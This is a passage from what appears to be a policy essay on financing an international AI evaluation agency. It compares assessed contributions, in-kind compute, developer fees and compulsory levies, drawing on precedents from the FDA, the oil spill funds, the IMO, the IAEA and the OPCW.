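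Nobody has proposed dividing the fund by the UN scale, but doing so gives an idea of how hard the target would be to reach. If every state gave in proportion to its UN rate, the United States would give $660 million and China about $600 million. If neither contributed, a state rated at 5 per cent would have to give about $259 million instead of $150 million. These sums help explain why the fund's supporters are likely to look to companies. In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended that a global fund accept both public and private contributions, including those in kind.

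Contributions in kind would probably be computing power or access to models. They could be very useful, but they also help companies win customers. A university that trains its students on one company's free servers may start paying for them when the offer ends. The fund could reduce this risk by accepting cash where possible and letting recipients choose the supplier.

### Fees and levies on developers

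Developers have the money, and it seems fair for them to pay for checking the products they profit from. Whether this would compromise an agency depends mostly on how it collected the money.

Company gifts are the worst form of funding, because a company can stop giving after a bad result. Some evaluators try to avoid this problem. For example, METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, does not take payment from developers for its evaluations. But it has used free access and computing credits from them, so it still depends on their cooperation.

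If the agency charged a fee for each test, the company could not simply withdraw its support, but the agency would have a reason to keep its customers happy. The United States has charged drug companies for reviewing new medicines since 1992. The fees let the regulator hire more reviewers and shorten waiting times, and in return it accepted deadlines for its decisions. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. This suggests that the conditions attached to a fee can harm an agency's work even when every reviewer is honest, but it does not show that companies bought approval.

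AI developers release models quickly, so they would certainly want deadlines for an agency's reviews. An agency that charged them would do better to have its fees set by law and to promise no particular speed in return. It would also need another source of income, or it would lose money whenever it advised against a release.

A compulsory levy is a safer way to fund an agency because it gives the companies that pay less control. Since the 1970s, governments have run international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year must contribute in proportion to the amount, and they get no seat or service in return. An AI treaty could similarly charge developers above a certain size in proportion to the computing power they use for training. This would require reliable figures on computing power, which an agency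 that monitored chips would collect anyway.

Even with a levy on AI companies, the agency would still depend on the largest governments. Most of the money would come from companies in the United States and China, and either government could forbid its companies to pay. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, has a related problem. It charges its members mainly by the size of their merchant fleets, so Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are among its largest contributors. Critics have long complained that these states listen closely to shipowners. If AI companies paid through their governments, each government might come to think its companies should have a say in the agency's budget.

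### Which money for which work

Assessed contributions best protect an agency from the wishes of individual donors, so they should pay for the inspectors, laboratories and scientific findings that can embarrass a government or a company, and for the head's salary. Voluntary contributions are more acceptable for training and equipment, where a donor's preferences may distort the choice of projects but cannot change a finding. A compulsory levy on companies could add to assessed income if it went into the general budget and gave them no say over how the agency spent it.

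The IAEA broadly follows this division. Its members must pay into the regular budget, which covers most inspections, and they fund most technical help voluntarily. Some governments also give extra money for inspections.

A legal duty to pay does not protect an agency from pressure by its largest contributor. The United States was obliged to pay 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget when it threatened to withhold the money in a dispute over the director-general, José Bustani. A reserve equal to a full year's budget would give a director-general time to resist such a threat, provided that members were required to fund it.

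A lower ceiling on each state's share would make an agency less dependent on one country. In 1985 the Swedish prime minister, Olof Palme, suggested that no state should pay more than about a tenth of the UN's budget, but governments never adopted the idea. In the $10 million agency, if every UN member joined and nobody paid more than 10 per cent, a state rated at 5 per cent would owe about $690,000. That is slightly more than it would owe if the United States stayed out and the 10 per cent ceiling didn't exist, so its finance ministry would probably rather risk the United States staying out than accept the ceiling.
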